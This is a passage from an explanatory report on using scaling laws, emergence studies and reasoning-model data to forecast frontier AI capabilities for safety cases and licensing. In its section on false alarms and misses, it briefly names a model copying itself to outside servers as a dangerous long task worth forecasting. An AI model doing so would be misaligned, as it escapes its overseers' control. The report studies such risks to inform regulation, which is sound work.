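If it is safe to extrapolate to 20 times the compute of a proxy run, a developer planning a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need a proxy run of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 5% of the planned compute. A regulator could reasonably ask for that, although the 20-fold limit was found on such small models that it may not apply at the frontier.

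Even a small error in a loss forecast can equal a large difference in compute, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. At 100 times Chinchilla's compute, the Hoffmann formula predicts a loss of 1.81. A model whose actual loss was 1% lower would match the formula's prediction for nearly three times the compute.

### Errors in the constants

The published Hoffmann constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in a chart and repeated the fit. They traced the problem to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the runs' errors instead of adding them up. Stopping early produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about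 600,000 training runs.

The refitted values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table applies both sets of constants to Chinchilla and to larger runs that split the extra compute evenly.

| Training compute | Loss, published constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10 times Chinchilla | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 100 times | 1.814 | 1.886 |
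| 1,000 times | 1.778 | 1.863 |
| Unlimited | 1.690 | 1.817 |

The two forecasts are close for Chinchilla, but the gap between them grows with compute. At 100 times Chinchilla's compute, the published constants give a loss below E, the lowest loss possible for any model under the refitted constants. At 1,000 times, about the scale of today's largest runs, the forecasts differ by 0.085, which is more than the reduction in loss from the first tenfold increase in compute. The refit describes the data better but is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03 on E alone. Forecasting too high a loss is the dangerous mistake in a safety case, so a cautious developer would quote a figure near the bottom of the plausible range.

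Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) are more reassuring in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They found that the published parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from counts calculated from the models' designs, but that the choice between them barely affected the constants or the rule of thumb that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters from every model had a larger effect. Researchers could easily make that mistake, because they disagree about whether to count the table that turns tokens into numbers. In the trials, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 and E from 1.57 to 1.90, although the largest number of parameters added or subtracted was nearly the size of the smallest model. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on the Hoffmann results. That is fair for a developer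 deciding how much data to use, but a safety case depends on the loss itself, so an error of even 0.1 in E would matter.

The forecast also depends on whether the fitted curve includes the floor E. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports that nearly all studies that leave it out find loss proportional to C<sup>−0.05</sup>, an 11% fall for every tenfold increase in compute. In the worked example above, which includes a floor, the fall was under 4%. Leaving out the floor would at least be cautious, since it predicts a stronger model than the developer is likely to get.

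### When the large run follows a different recipe

These forecasts all assume that the developer trains the large model the same way as the small ones. The most expensive known failure of that assumption involved the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law based on runs that all used the same schedule, and they took some of their losses from partway through. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than they would have been in a run planned to end there.

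This contributed to bad advice about how to use additional compute. Under the 2020 law, a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend multiplying each by about 3.2. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the newer advice helped as much as having 1.75 times the compute for models the size of GPT-2, and 4 times for models the size of Google's PaLM. A developer who forecast loss under the old advice and then trained under the new would have achieved a lower loss than forecast.

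Developers cannot tune the learning rate on the large run. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tuned it on a proxy model and used a standard rule to carry it over to larger ones. If the setting transfers badly, the large model is weaker than forecast and the developer has wasted money. The safety problem is a large model that is stronger than forecast, which can happen when the developer tunes the small runs carelessly and the large one well. A reviewer should therefore check how much effort went into tuning the small runs.

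A run can also fall outside the range of its ladder because of its ratio of data to parameters. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but many developers use far more because they want a small model that is cheap to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens would take the same compute as Chinchilla. The published constants give a loss of 1.96 for this model and the refitted constants give 2.03, a gap twice as large as for Chinchilla. A developer planning such a model needs proxy runs with similarly high ratios.

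The choice of data seems to matter less than some comparisons suggest. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for Gopher's compute, the Hoffmann results imply a best size of 40 billion parameters on one dataset and 73 billion on another. But these figures come from different estimation methods. By interpolation from a table by Hoffmann and colleagues, the method behind the higher figure gives about 60 billion on their main dataset, so most of the difference is due to the method. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the best split of compute between model size and data was nearly the same for web text and computer code.

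The loss depends heavily on the text used to measure it. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on GitHub code and 1.11 bits per byte on a set of mathematics problems. Unless the developer fixes the test text in advance, it could meet almost any forecast by choosing easier text.

A shortage of text causes a different error. The Hoffmann formula assumes that the model sees each token once, and an even split at 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute requires 44 trillion tokens. A developer with less text can repeat some of it, but a repeated token usually reduces the loss less than a new one. Counting repeats as new text therefore makes the forecast loss too low. The model then performs worse than forecast, which does not harm the safety case.

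A new architecture needs its own ladder of small training runs. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to diffusion models, which fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. The best model size and amount of data grew with compute at similar rates, but diffusion models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as under the Hoffmann rule, and a correspondingly smaller model. Less visible changes can also affect results. Chinchilla and Gopher used different algorithms for adjusting the weights, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that switching to Chinchilla's algorithm alone improved results.

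### What a loss forecast leaves open

A developer can make a defensible forecast of the model's average prediction error if it declares its recipe, tunes its proxy runs properly, brings the largest of them close to the planned compute and fixes the test text. But that average is a poor guide to any single ability. If one token in 100,000 comes from technical writing about viruses, and the loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1, the overall loss falls by only 0.00001. None of these methods could detect such a small change, even though the model has improved greatly in a subject that regulators worry about.

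Loss is an imperfect guide to scores on broad benchmarks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) report wide differences in benchmark scores between models with similar compute, and sometimes a pretrained model scores below another that used less. Krajewski and colleagues forecast scores more accurately by predicting them directly from compute than by predicting loss and then converting it into a score, because errors accumulate over the two steps. Their average error was about two percentage points at up to 6.7 times the compute, but none of their twelve benchmarks measured a dangerous capability.

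Kaplan points out that pretraining loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, general ability still rises about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier.

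## Evidence from experiments on sudden abilities: getting from loss to dangerous capabilities

A developer that has forecast its model's loss must still work out what a model with that loss can do. Researchers call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly at some scale after little or no sign at smaller scales. If dangerous capabilities are emergent, the full-sized model could be dangerous even if every proxy run looked harmless. Since 2022 researchers have argued over how common emergence is and how much of it comes from how they score the tests.

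### Abilities that appeared at a certain size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, they collected dozens of such abilities from published results and plotted test scores against training compute for several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA. In many of the tests, the prompt contained a few worked examples followed by a new question.

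On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but the jump came at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP did much better. Wei and colleagues warn that with better training data, a model may gain an ability at lower compute. A threshold measured on one family of models may therefore be wrong for another.

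In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it beat chance. The GPT-3 team's explanation was plausible, and someone reviewing an inability argument based on it would have had little reason to reject it. The next smaller PaLM model had used about a tenth of the larger one's compute, so the scores do not show whether the ability appeared all at once or improved steadily between those two scales.

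Training methods can also start to work only at a certain scale. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models trained with 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP or less worse at unfamiliar tasks but improved a model trained with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Other researchers soon got the method to work on smaller models of a different design. Still, a developer who had tried the method only on proxy runs might have concluded that it was useless and left its effect out of the safety margin.

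### All-or-nothing marking

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Under the usual rule for arithmetic, a model that answers 5,187 when the answer is 5,137 scores zero, the same as it would for a nonsense answer. The researchers instead gave partial credit on addition problems. Quanta Magazine reports that larger models then got steadily more of the digits right, with no sudden jump.

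Wei and colleagues had already seen signs of this. On six emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models that scored near chance. But they thought the marking method could at best partly explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get partly right. They also could not use the improving loss to predict the scale at which scores would jump.

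Suppose a task has 20 steps and is marked all-or-nothing, so a single mistake means failure. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p<sup>20</sup>.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task | At least one success in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 80% | 1% | 11% |
| 90% | 12% | 73% |
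| 95% | 36% | 99% |

When accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, the success rate on the whole task rises about thirtyfold. A tester who gave the 80% model 50 such tasks would have a better than even chance of seeing no successes, and might reasonably report that the model could not do them.

This is reassuring for a scientist who wants to know how models learn. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that bigger models perform better but that there is no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts". A regulator has less reason to be reassured, because an attack on a power company's network succeeds only if every step works, and the chance of that can rise very quickly while the model's skill at each step improves slowly. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters for policy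 may be all-or-nothing by nature.

The two kinds of score can be far apart in software engineering. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark published in November 2026, the best coding agents pass almost two thirds of the individual tests but complete only 8 of the 101 tasks.

A regulator can still use the gradual measure. The capture-the-flag exercises in the cyber template are scored only on whether the player finds the hidden string. If testers marked each stage of the break-in separately, they could see progress well before the first complete success. They would also need to know how mistakes at individual steps affect success on the whole task. Suppose the model in the 80% row can notice a failed step and retry it once. Its accuracy per step rises to 96%, and its success on the whole task rises from 1% to 44%. Attackers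 can often repeat a failed cyberattack cheaply, so even a 1% success rate could be dangerous, while failed laboratory work usually costs more to repeat.

### Jumps that survive a change of marking

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against loss instead of compute. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or the amount of text they were trained on. This supports forecasting ability from loss, at least while the data and architecture stay the same.

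On eight of the datasets, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Du and colleagues suggest that these four are harder. The 2.2 figure applies only to their mixture of text, so another developer could not use it as a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

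To test the marking explanation, Du and colleagues rescored the exams by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually. It stayed flat until about the same loss. Another gradual measure, the Brier score, did improve earlier, but they discount this because a model can improve its Brier score just by spreading its probability more evenly over the wrong answers. A sceptic could reply that even this is a sign of learning, although a tester could not use it to predict when the model would start answering correctly.

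Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. This is a reasonable number of proxy runs, but all 28 models scored close to chance on the four harder datasets. A developer with only these results would have had good curves for trivia and reading comprehension, but no sign that models would soon be able to solve exam questions and word problems.

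Other experiments also indicate that the way answers are marked does not fully explain sudden jumps in ability. Snell and colleagues still saw a jump on MMLU and on a test of common sense when they measured performance by the probability a model gave to the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several gradual measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the mathematical form of a score matters less than whether the score reflects real mastery of the task.

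*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) raises a different problem for anyone who relies on proxy runs. The researchers trained models on addition using different random seeds, which change details such as the starting weights, and tested how well the skill carried over to numbers of other lengths. The results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, and the clusters remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marking with the loss on the worst token in each answer. If frontier models behave like this, two runs on the same training plan could end up with different abilities, and a developer with one proxy run at each size would not find out. However, the evidence comes from simple tasks, and nobody is likely to repeat a frontier run several times to check.

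### Forecasting scores from smaller models

OpenAI forecast more than loss for GPT-4. It also forecast how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted this formula:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC<sup>−k</sup>

C is training compute, and α and k are constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest one. Performance on individual problems also sometimes declined as models grew. The method needs problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It therefore can't forecast performance on problems that no small model can solve, which is where a new ability would show up.

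Krajewski and colleagues offered the best recent defence of direct prediction in December 2025, and their formula has the same shape:

−log Q = A/C<sup>α</sup>

Q is accuracy after a correction for lucky guesses, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If Q rises from 20% to 30% with ten times the compute, the formula predicts 41% after another tenfold increase. The study's 130 experiments used models of up to 17 billion parameters. The average error was about two percentage points, but errors ranged from half a point on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on grade-school mathematics. Even a two-point error can matter a lot on a long task. If a task has 20 steps, 90% accuracy per step gives a 12% chance of completing it, while 88% gives 8% and 92% gives 19%.

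They also state that the method works only if the composition of the training data stays the same. When they trained on ordinary web text alone, scores on code and mathematics fell back to chance. They tested a single training recipe and did not study post-training. They fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Extrapolation is unreliable below a minimum amount of compute, which differs by benchmark.

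The last condition makes the method hard to use in an inability argument. Krajewski and colleagues would discard the results if today's models scored at chance on a dangerous task. The method may work if the models score well above chance, but then the developer would find it harder to argue that the next model will be safe.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth relationship between pretraining loss and score in 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to use, or improved suddenly. Only the sudden improvements are emergence in the worrying sense, so the 61% failure rate overstates the danger. But it does show that a reviewer should ask for evidence of a trend on the particular task rather than assume one exists.

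Small changes in method could also alter the trend. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web text, the training dataset that had looked better for one task looked worse. A test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another. Another trend seemed to be missing only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may eventually overcome these problems, as they did in training neural networks.

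The two studies are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the recipe, kept the data fixed and removed scores near chance, while Lourie and colleagues examined published results that had much less in common. A developer can meet the stricter conditions in its own laboratory, unless its existing models don't yet show the ability in question, which leaves it nothing to extrapolate from.

### Predicting a jump before it happens

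Snell and colleagues tried to solve that remaining problem. They took partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, nearly all of which scored at chance on the task, and fine-tuned each version on examples of it. The fine-tuned versions began to score above chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in training, than the versions without fine-tuning. Using more examples moved this point earlier still. By measuring how the point moved as they used fewer examples, the researchers could estimate where it would occur with only the handful that fit in a prompt.

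They described a model's score with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

Score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss, E is the loss at which the ability appears, B is the score from guessing, and A sets how fast the score improves after that. While L is above E, the bracket is zero and the score stays at B. A second formula describes how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

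E(D) = k × (log D)<sup>α</sup> + C

Here k, α and C are constants fitted to the experiments, and C no longer means compute. Setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the predicted loss for a model that has not been fine-tuned on the task.

The researchers checked the predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which had acquired the abilities. The best prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four test tasks. They then removed the stronger versions of the small model to see how early the method would still work. Compared with the first model to show the ability, it worked with up to 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on grade-school mathematics, 2.3 times less on judging grammar, and 1.9 times less on common sense.

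This is progress on a problem that had no known solution, but it gives little warning. A fourfold lead would require a proxy run with a quarter of the planned compute, and a twofold lead would require half, whereas 5% might be enough to forecast loss. Frontier developers have often scaled up by more than this. According to remarks by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team transcribed in the notes *GPT 4.5*, each whole number in the GPT series conventionally meant a hundredfold increase.

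The permitted error also corresponds to a large difference in compute. By the Hoffmann formula, models with 3 billion and 13 billion parameters differ in loss by about 0.1 when both train on a trillion tokens. The larger model takes 4.3 times the compute, a gap roughly as large as the best lead the method achieved. Loss falls more slowly at the scale of Chinchilla, so reducing it by 0.1 there takes about 30 times the compute under the published constants and more under the refitted ones.

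Applying the method to dangerous capabilities would raise practical problems. It often needs a few hundred examples of the task, so someone would have to write a training set for, say, designing a pathogen and then train a model on it. Snell and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

### OpenAI's losses and the abilities that came with them

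In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a sample of its own source code, which it had kept out of the training data. In the accompanying essay, Pachocki linked some of these values to abilities, which KIberblick set out in a table. These are the main entries:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Abilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
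| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown |

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what they will be, even though OpenAI has more private data about its models than any regulator is likely to see, and he thinks it possible that nobody is testing for them today. The GPT-4.5 team had described the same difficulty. They could predict loss, and lower loss brought greater intelligence, but in ways they called "intangible, amazing, mysterious".

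The table matches abilities to losses only in hindsight. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart. Mowshowitz also notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to post-training and reasoning models. Models with nearly the same loss can therefore have very different abilities. This was not true of the models that Du and colleagues compared, which had only been pretrained.

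Some also doubt the measurements. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports concern that the figures may not correct for this. OpenAI admits that the sample of held-out code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

If the figures are right, there may not be much time to find out what to test for. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the series, with losses falling by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

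### False alarms and misses

A licensing regulator could treat some dangerous capabilities as developing gradually. Recalling facts about a pathogen and explaining a known software flaw resemble the trivia and reading tests on which scores rose steadily, and testers can measure both abilities on existing models. This inference is uncertain, because MMLU also tests knowledge and its scores jumped. A developer who claims that an ability develops gradually should have to show its curve, with scores well above chance on several models.

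Long autonomous tasks, such as a complete cyberattack or a model copying itself to outside servers and staying there, deserve more suspicion because they require many steps in a row, so success could go from very rare to common within one generation of models. The regulator could ask for forecasts for each step and for the whole task, and for an estimate of how often the model will catch its own mistakes. No forecast exists for abilities that nobody has thought to test, so the decision has to rest on something else, such as limits on the size of the jump from the last model.

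Even with a good forecast, the regulator has to choose between two kinds of error. A miss is a permit for a model that turns out to have the dangerous capability. A false alarm is a refusal for a model that would have lacked it. If a miss costs M, a false alarm costs F, and the forecast probability of the capability is p, refusing is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F/(F + M)

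If approving a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the regulator should refuse any model whose probability of being dangerous is above 5%. It would then refuse many harmless models. Of the models refused at a probability just above 5%, about 19 in 20 would be harmless.

Snell and colleagues applied their method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost never solved. They predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range from 250 billion to 500 billion. Suppose that solving these problems were a dangerous capability. A regulator who followed the 5% rule would cap models of this family at 250 billion parameters, while one who waited until the capability was nearly certain would set the cap at 500 billion. If the training data grew in proportion to the parameters, the larger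 model would use four times as much compute, so a developer could lose much of a generation's progress under the lower cap.

The 90% range covers noise in the fit, but not the possibility that the method fails on a new kind of task. Four correct predictions cannot rule that out, since a method that worked only half the time would get four in a row right 6% of the time. Snell and colleagues also chose tasks that larger models had already learned, so their main tests could not measure how often the method predicts an ability that never appears. They could not check the APPS prediction, because Meta had released no larger LLaMA 2 model. A regulator using the method today would have to set its cap without a measured rate for either kind of error.

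## Evidence from reasoning models: when a new training method breaks the forecast

The forecasts described so far all assume that the planned model will turn training into ability at about the same rate as its predecessors. That assumption failed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Much of its skill comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after the developer has measured the pretraining loss.

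### How a model learns from checking its answers

The developer starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics questions with a definite answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical arrangement. The model attempts each problem 16 times, with up to 12,288 tokens of working and 2,048 for the solution. A program gives each attempt a reward, say 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and compares it with the other attempts at the same problem:

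advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training algorithm changes the weights to make the model more likely to write what it wrote in the right attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the wrong ones. It repeats this with more problems for thousands of rounds. Nobody shows the model a correct method. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

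Pretraining loss doesn't capture any of this because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Measuring it again afterwards would probably not help much, because loss is an average over single tokens of text that someone else wrote, while the reward depends on whether thousands of tokens of the model's own reasoning end in the right answer.

The compute figure can also fail to reveal a new training method. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero, only 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised the total by about a third. OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3.

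### Equal loss, unequal ability

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published figures that show how far loss and ability can diverge. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report on Kaplan's article, gives the numbers. The figures use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one score. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The last column below adds Epoch's own public scores.

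| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, has a clearly lower loss than either, but its score falls between theirs.

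GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, a 22-point gain would need a fall in loss of about 0.062. Pretraining alone would have taken nearly three years to achieve that at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year that Cotra and Denain found, whereas OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. The three-year estimate is rough because it uses only two models to relate loss to score, but a line through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would give an even longer wait.

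This would have falsified the five-link inability argument's third claim, that a model with a given loss will not exceed a stated level of general ability. A developer could have forecast o3's loss perfectly and still have underestimated its general ability by about 20 points, which is an error in the dangerous direction.

These figures have limitations. Reasoning models differ from earlier models in more than reinforcement learning. They also spend far more computation on each answer, which accounts for some of their lead. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in the public one, although this matters little for comparisons within a company. Kaplan also picked these models to argue against limits based on loss alone.

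The index also needs some caution. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic uses Epoch's method and adds its own benchmarks. A page of notes called *Epoch AI* warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because little data connects the internal benchmarks with the public ones. Still, the pattern does not depend on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, because the public index puts the four OpenAI models in the same order, and the uncertainty ranges for GPT-4.5 and o1 do not overlap. Neither index directly measures dangerous capabilities.

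Anthropic's models from 2026 are a less dramatic case. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, and the score rose by 4.8 points. An unreleased model from August had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower. Lower loss generally comes with a higher score in this series, but a forecaster who relied on that trend could easily be wrong by several points, even without a breakthrough between models.

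### A change of pace across the industry

In Epoch's public data, the best score on its index grew 90% faster over two recent years than over the two years before, and Epoch dates the acceleration to April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, sped up by 40% that October. April was five months before the first reasoning model, so either the date is approximate or something other than reasoning models had already begun to speed up progress.

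Epoch AI also reports that the frontier for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024. If the frontier had risen by 6 points a year from there, the best model of November 2025 would have scored between 138 and 139, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of progress, judging each curve by how well it predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. The fourth, WeirdML, which allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data.

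All three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch warns that other subjects may not have gained as much. By the same reasoning, a reviewer should worry more about a sudden gain in hacking than in biological weapons work, because a program can check at once whether a software attack succeeded, while checking a biological design usually takes a laboratory. Epoch also cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the longer running times introduced in the same months.

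The industry average hides differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of notes begun that year and still updated, points out that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Yet Claude Sonnet had already gained 10 points at constant loss by February 2025. A capability trend can therefore stay smooth while the source of the capability changes, so a reviewer should not assume that loss explains a smooth trend.

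In 2026, the mismatch between loss and ability reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but METR found that scores on the index did not speed up to match, 机器之心 reports. One ordinary explanation, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, outsiders could not have inferred this backlog of improvements from the company's released models.

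### Ivanov's estimate for open models

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve when loss stays the same. The data cover 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's Epoch score from the log-perplexity of its pretrained version and its release date. The release date captures whatever improved apart from loss.

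At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so the rise at fixed perplexity was 52% as large (range 35% to 75%). The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code, which addresses one of the complaints about OpenAI's figures.

The same may not hold for closed frontier models, as Ivanov acknowledges. The estimate is based on only 19 models and can change considerably when each company is analyzed separately. Epoch AI also reports some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If this tuning has increased over time, it accounts for part of the 6.9 points.

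The estimate is still useful for setting a safety margin. On Ivanov's figures, a developer that relies on the relation between loss and ability in year-old models should expect a new model to score about 7 points higher than that relation implies, even with a perfect loss forecast. But every model in the data was already a reasoning model, so the estimate covers steady improvement of a known method and leaves out the jump when the method was introduced. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 was three times as large and took less than a year.

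### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning followed a law of its own, a developer could forecast loss with one formula and add the gains from post-training with another. Khatri and colleagues looked for such a law in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted this curve:

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

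- R is the share of test problems the model solves after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.
- R<sub>0</sub> is the share it solved at the start.
- A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute.
- C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, suppose a model starts out solving 20% of the problems, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the midpoint at 5,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It would solve 40% of the problems at 5,000 hours, 52% at 20,000, 56% at 50,000 and 58% at 100,000.

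In the largest experiment, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, then continued the run to 100,000. The results followed the prediction closely. The same was true of a larger model when they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued to 45,000. These forecasts extended compute by only a factor of two or three, whereas OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 covered a factor of 10,000. There may also be little change left to predict late in a run.

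The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and a different training objective also raised it. Some recipes that led at low compute later fell behind. Letting the model reason at greater length, for example, slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A developer who tried two recipes briefly and based a forecast on the early leader could underestimate what the other would achieve.

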